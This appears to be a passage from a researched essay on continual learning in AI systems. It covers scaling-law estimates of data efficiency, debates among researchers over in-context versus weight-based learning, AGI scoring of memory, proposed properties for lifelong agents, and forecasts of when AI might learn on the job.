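E is the error that remains however large N and D become. If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget optimally between weights and data, then:

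A / N^α = (β / α) × B / D^β

With unlimited weights, the term A / N^α disappears. The developer can then use less data and still reach the same error. The amount of data can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β / α)^(1 / β)

The study estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5 that Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need thousands of times as much text as a person. This is good evidence that size alone will not be enough, but it applies only to models that learn as the formula describes.

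Amodei replies that the comparison is wrong because a model starts with random weights, whereas a child's brain starts with structure from evolution. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. Patel answers that the human genome holds only 3 GB, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied a good learning method, but not the finished weights. He adds that evolution cannot explain why a pretrained model still needs so many experts for each new skill, when an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

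But slow learning may not matter much for common work. If it cost $20 million to teach a model to code invoices, and 100,000 companies used it, each company's share would be $200. Patel makes this argument in the June 2026 essay, a change from his position a year earlier. He still thinks the argument fails for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. In the bookkeeper's case, many companies can share the cost of teaching double entry, but the other companies don't need to know how this owner files her van lease.

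Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents lack continual learning and cannot yet use computers well, among other weaknesses. He called these problems difficult but tractable, and thought they would take about a decade to solve. By the definitions in the opening section, he is describing incremental research. Sutskever, by contrast, doubts that existing methods can produce human-like generalisation at all.

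### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation.

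A very small agent shows why this would matter. Suppose the bookkeeper has to predict whether a supplier will bill this month, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each month there is a 10% chance that the supplier switches between billing and not billing, and over many years it bills in half the months. An agent that must always make the same prediction does best with 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that repeats last month's result is wrong one time in ten, so its error is 0.10. It does better without knowing more about the supplier overall, because it tracks the supplier's current behavior.

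In the example, a model with fixed weights can also repeat last month's result if the scaffold puts that result in its context. The big world hypothesis therefore gives a strong reason for an agent to keep adapting, but not for storing the adaptation in its weights. To justify updating the weights, Sutton and Javed also need to claim that some changes are too large or too subtle for a context window.

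The founders are much more optimistic about forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, but if he is right about forgetting, that problem is one of engineering. His evidence doesn't yet support the claim, because the experiments with continual backpropagation mainly showed that small networks could keep learning, not that they kept everything they had learned. The founders also have a company to promote.

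Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik call for a more complete redesign. In a March 2026 paper, they propose an architecture that combines learning from observation, learning from action and a control system that switches between them. Without thinking about it, a human bookkeeper watches how her predecessor closes the month, tries an entry herself, and decides when she has seen enough to stop asking. With a language model, the developer makes most of those decisions by choosing the data and when to train.

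An engineer could reply that software around the model can take over this control. SEAL already lets a model write its own training material, and companies sell weekly retraining from customers' feedback. But people still decide what counts as success in those systems, and the three researchers want the agent to generate its own signals of success. Their proposal is only a design, so it cannot show that less ambitious combinations would fail.

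### Learning linear algebra from a textbook in the context

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more specific reason why context might never be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he considers a model trained to imitate a learner, such as a person. The weights in the learner's brain change over millions of steps. After training, the model has to reproduce the results of those steps with fixed weights, which Byrnes calls impossible.

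Byrnes imagines a developer who removes everything connected with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data and then puts several textbooks on the subject in the model's context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks. A person could do so after some weeks or months of study.

The argument depends on the fact that a language model processes each new token through its layers in order, and each layer can only use results from the layers below it. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A person can learn about matrices one day and build on that knowledge the next. A model that has not learned any of these ideas would have to work out all of them, in order, within a single pass, and it may run out of layers.

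One commenter replied that the model can write its conclusions down. It might work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and read that explanation when processing later tokens. The lower layers then receive a result that previously took many layers to reach, so the model can take more steps than fit in one pass. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just more textbook material, and he saw no reason why a model that cannot understand the original in one pass should understand its own version.

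Another commenter pointed out that most of what a model works out cannot return to its bottom layer in one token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, while a layer with 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each holds about 131,000 bits. The key-value cache preserves more, but a layer can read only what the same layer or lower ones produced. A long explanation can carry much more than one token, and reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers.

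As Byrnes says, nobody has run the holdout experiment. The available evidence counts against a very strong version of his claim. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model could combine invented statements in its context, and Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, mostly from a grammar book. But invented categories are much shallower than linear algebra, and a new language resembles others in the model's training data. A holdout experiment would be expensive because a developer would have to train a capable model from scratch on filtered data, but both sides would learn more from it than from further argument.

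Byrnes doesn't rule out methods that keep changing the weights, such as training a model on what it has just learned in context, but he says the continual learning would then come from the training program and not from imitation. One commenter mentioned a Sakana AI method that turns a document almost instantly into a LoRA adapter. Byrnes finds it interesting but does not count it as continual learning in his sense. The first commenter argued that automating AI research might not need ideas as new as linear algebra once was, because models already know the relevant mathematics from training.

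### Do notes count as memory?

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Khoja and Hiscott use a definition of AGI from an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which each of ten abilities is worth 10 points. The test of long-term memory storage excludes external aids such as a searchable database, so GPT-5 could score zero on it even though ChatGPT had been saving memories for over a year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe large context windows and retrieval as ways to hide a missing ability.

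The obvious objection is that people use aids too. No company would test an accountant without her ledger, and an employer who wants the van lease in the right account doesn't care whether the rule is stored in the model's weights or in a file. If the test had given full marks for storage to models that use retrieval, GPT-5's total would have risen from 57 to 67 without any change to the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that removing the aids shows what they compensate for. A person with no long-term memory could keep a diary and still be unable to learn a trade. The score of zero is therefore useful for diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to how well a complete product would perform. Resolving this difference doesn't require a new experiment, because the two scores measure different things.

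### Ten properties and no agent with all of them

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, set a much higher target by listing ten properties they would want in an agent that learns throughout one continuous life. The examples on the right apply these properties to the bookkeeper.

| Property | What it would mean for the bookkeeper |
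|---|---|
| Task-free, non-episodic online learning | It keeps learning without anyone marking where jobs begin or resetting its mistakes |
| Sustainable stability and plasticity | It keeps old skills and can still learn new ones |
| Bounded adaptive capacity | It stays within fixed limits on storage and computation |
| Adaptive hierarchical computation | It spends little effort on a routine invoice and more on a strange one |
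| Active sensing | It chooses which records to examine and how closely |
| Persistent memory and long-range credit | It connects an audit finding with an entry from nine months ago |
| Reward-independent learning and transfer | It learns how suppliers number invoices before anyone asks it to find duplicates |
| Predictive world modelling and reasoning | It predicts how a late payment will affect next month's cash |
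| Outcome trade-offs | It weighs an early-payment discount against the risk of running short |
| Concurrent hierarchical planning | It closes the month while pursuing an overdue refund |

Existing methods may fully achieve one or several of these, but Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten. They also explain how an agent can look better than it is. It can avoid forgetting by no longer learning, by replaying everything it has seen, or by using a separate model for every task, but the last two need ever more storage or computation. An agent's performance on old work can also drop sharply when new work begins and then recover, which researchers call the stability gap. A test at the end would miss the drop, but a bookkeeping agent might already have made several wrong payments during a bad week.

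Combining existing methods may take more than engineering, because methods that work separately can interfere with each other. Replay, for example, protects old skills but uses up the limited storage that another property requires. This weakens an objection that the paper's title invites, which is that integration is what engineers do, so a well-funded team should be able to combine the parts if they exist. However, the absence of a successful test is weak evidence that a breakthrough is needed, since few teams have tried to build such an agent. Meinert and colleagues propose a small simulated world in which researchers could look for many of the abilities together. Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a company in London.

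Their target is also stricter than most employers need. Meinert and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn continually even if it lacks some of the ten properties. Their setting allows no resets or markers between tasks, but a company has month-ends, backups and an accountant who can say that the rules have changed. An agent that relied on these could be a good bookkeeper without meeting the academic standard.

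### Which disagreements would survive a shared target?

The forecasts look far apart, but they describe different achievements:

| Forecaster | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A single model that learns on the job | A good chance within one or two years |
| Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | Learning on the job as well as a person | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
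| Patel, June 2025 | The same | Even odds by 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's work | About a decade |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints. Mowshowitz would bet on an earlier date than 2032. These people disagree about when AI will reach the same target, so it will eventually be clear who was right. Amodei and Patel are harder to compare, because Amodei's main claim is that AI can be worth trillions of dollars without learning like a person, and Patel's later essay accepts much of this for common tasks.

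Lambert and Patel also disagree mostly about what the goal should be. A company can reorganise its work around an agent that learns little, for example by giving it the routine invoices and keeping an accountant for the rest. Mowshowitz expects companies to do this instead of waiting for an AI that fits "existing human-shaped holes". Patel compares such an agent with the editor he would otherwise hire, and finds that it falls short.

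Some factual disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the job. Amodei and Byrnes make different predictions about whether a model can master a deep new subject in its context, and the linear algebra experiment would test them. Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about how much of a typical job is particular to one employer. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent everything a company has written down and counting the mistakes it still makes after six months.

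### Would AI researchers find the missing idea sooner?

Kokotajlo expects human-like learning about four years before Patel because he expects AI to speed up the research. Once agents write code better than the best human programmers, he argues, progress that would have taken until 2032 could arrive in 2028. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers first update a model every week with data from its work, then every day, and later replace this awkward arrangement with something more elegant. A reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* makes the same argument, estimating that AI would shorten 5 to 15 years of remaining research to between one and three.

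That would require research to go about five times as fast. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If half the work is coding and agents make it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did their share instantly, they would have to take over at least 80% of the work to make research five times as fast. In February 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models made work at his company perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. With a 20% speed-up, research that would have taken ten years would still take more than eight, although he expects the speed-up to keep growing.

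Patel originally found the idea "super implausible" because people have searched for a general learning algorithm for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since researchers can discover how an ability works without having it, and AI systems with fixed weights already find new results in mathematics. By June 2026, Patel thought it was an open question whether inefficient learners could solve the remaining problems, and he criticised both those who dismiss the possibility and those who assume unlimited progress.

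Greenblatt expects companies to automate AI research fully before any model learns as efficiently as the best people. Models can make up for slow learning with more data, more computation and practice environments they build themselves. The reader who replied to Patel adds that tens of thousands of copies could collect experience and share it. Together, they might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job faster. Sharing experience works for repeated tasks such as handling invoices, but not for a situation that occurs only once.

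Patel points out that about two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the basic idea seems simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz estimates that full implementation took only about four months once the company knew the idea worked. Agents that code quickly would shorten the implementation. They would help less with the period before it unless they can also recognise a promising idea, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

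Agents do well when they can test an idea quickly and automatically. The Rio Times reports that in work at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In the Illinois experiment, the model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five, while three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. If the missing method for continual learning combines known parts, and a short test can show whether it works, agents could search for it by trying thousands of combinations.

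This kind of search is hard to apply to continual learning because the result that matters comes late. Testing whether an AI bookkeeper keeps improving for a year takes a year if it learns at a real company. A simulated company can get through the year in an afternoon, as Kongsilp's online shop nearly did, but then researchers have to know that the simulation includes what makes the real job difficult. Sutton and Javed think no simulator can include that.
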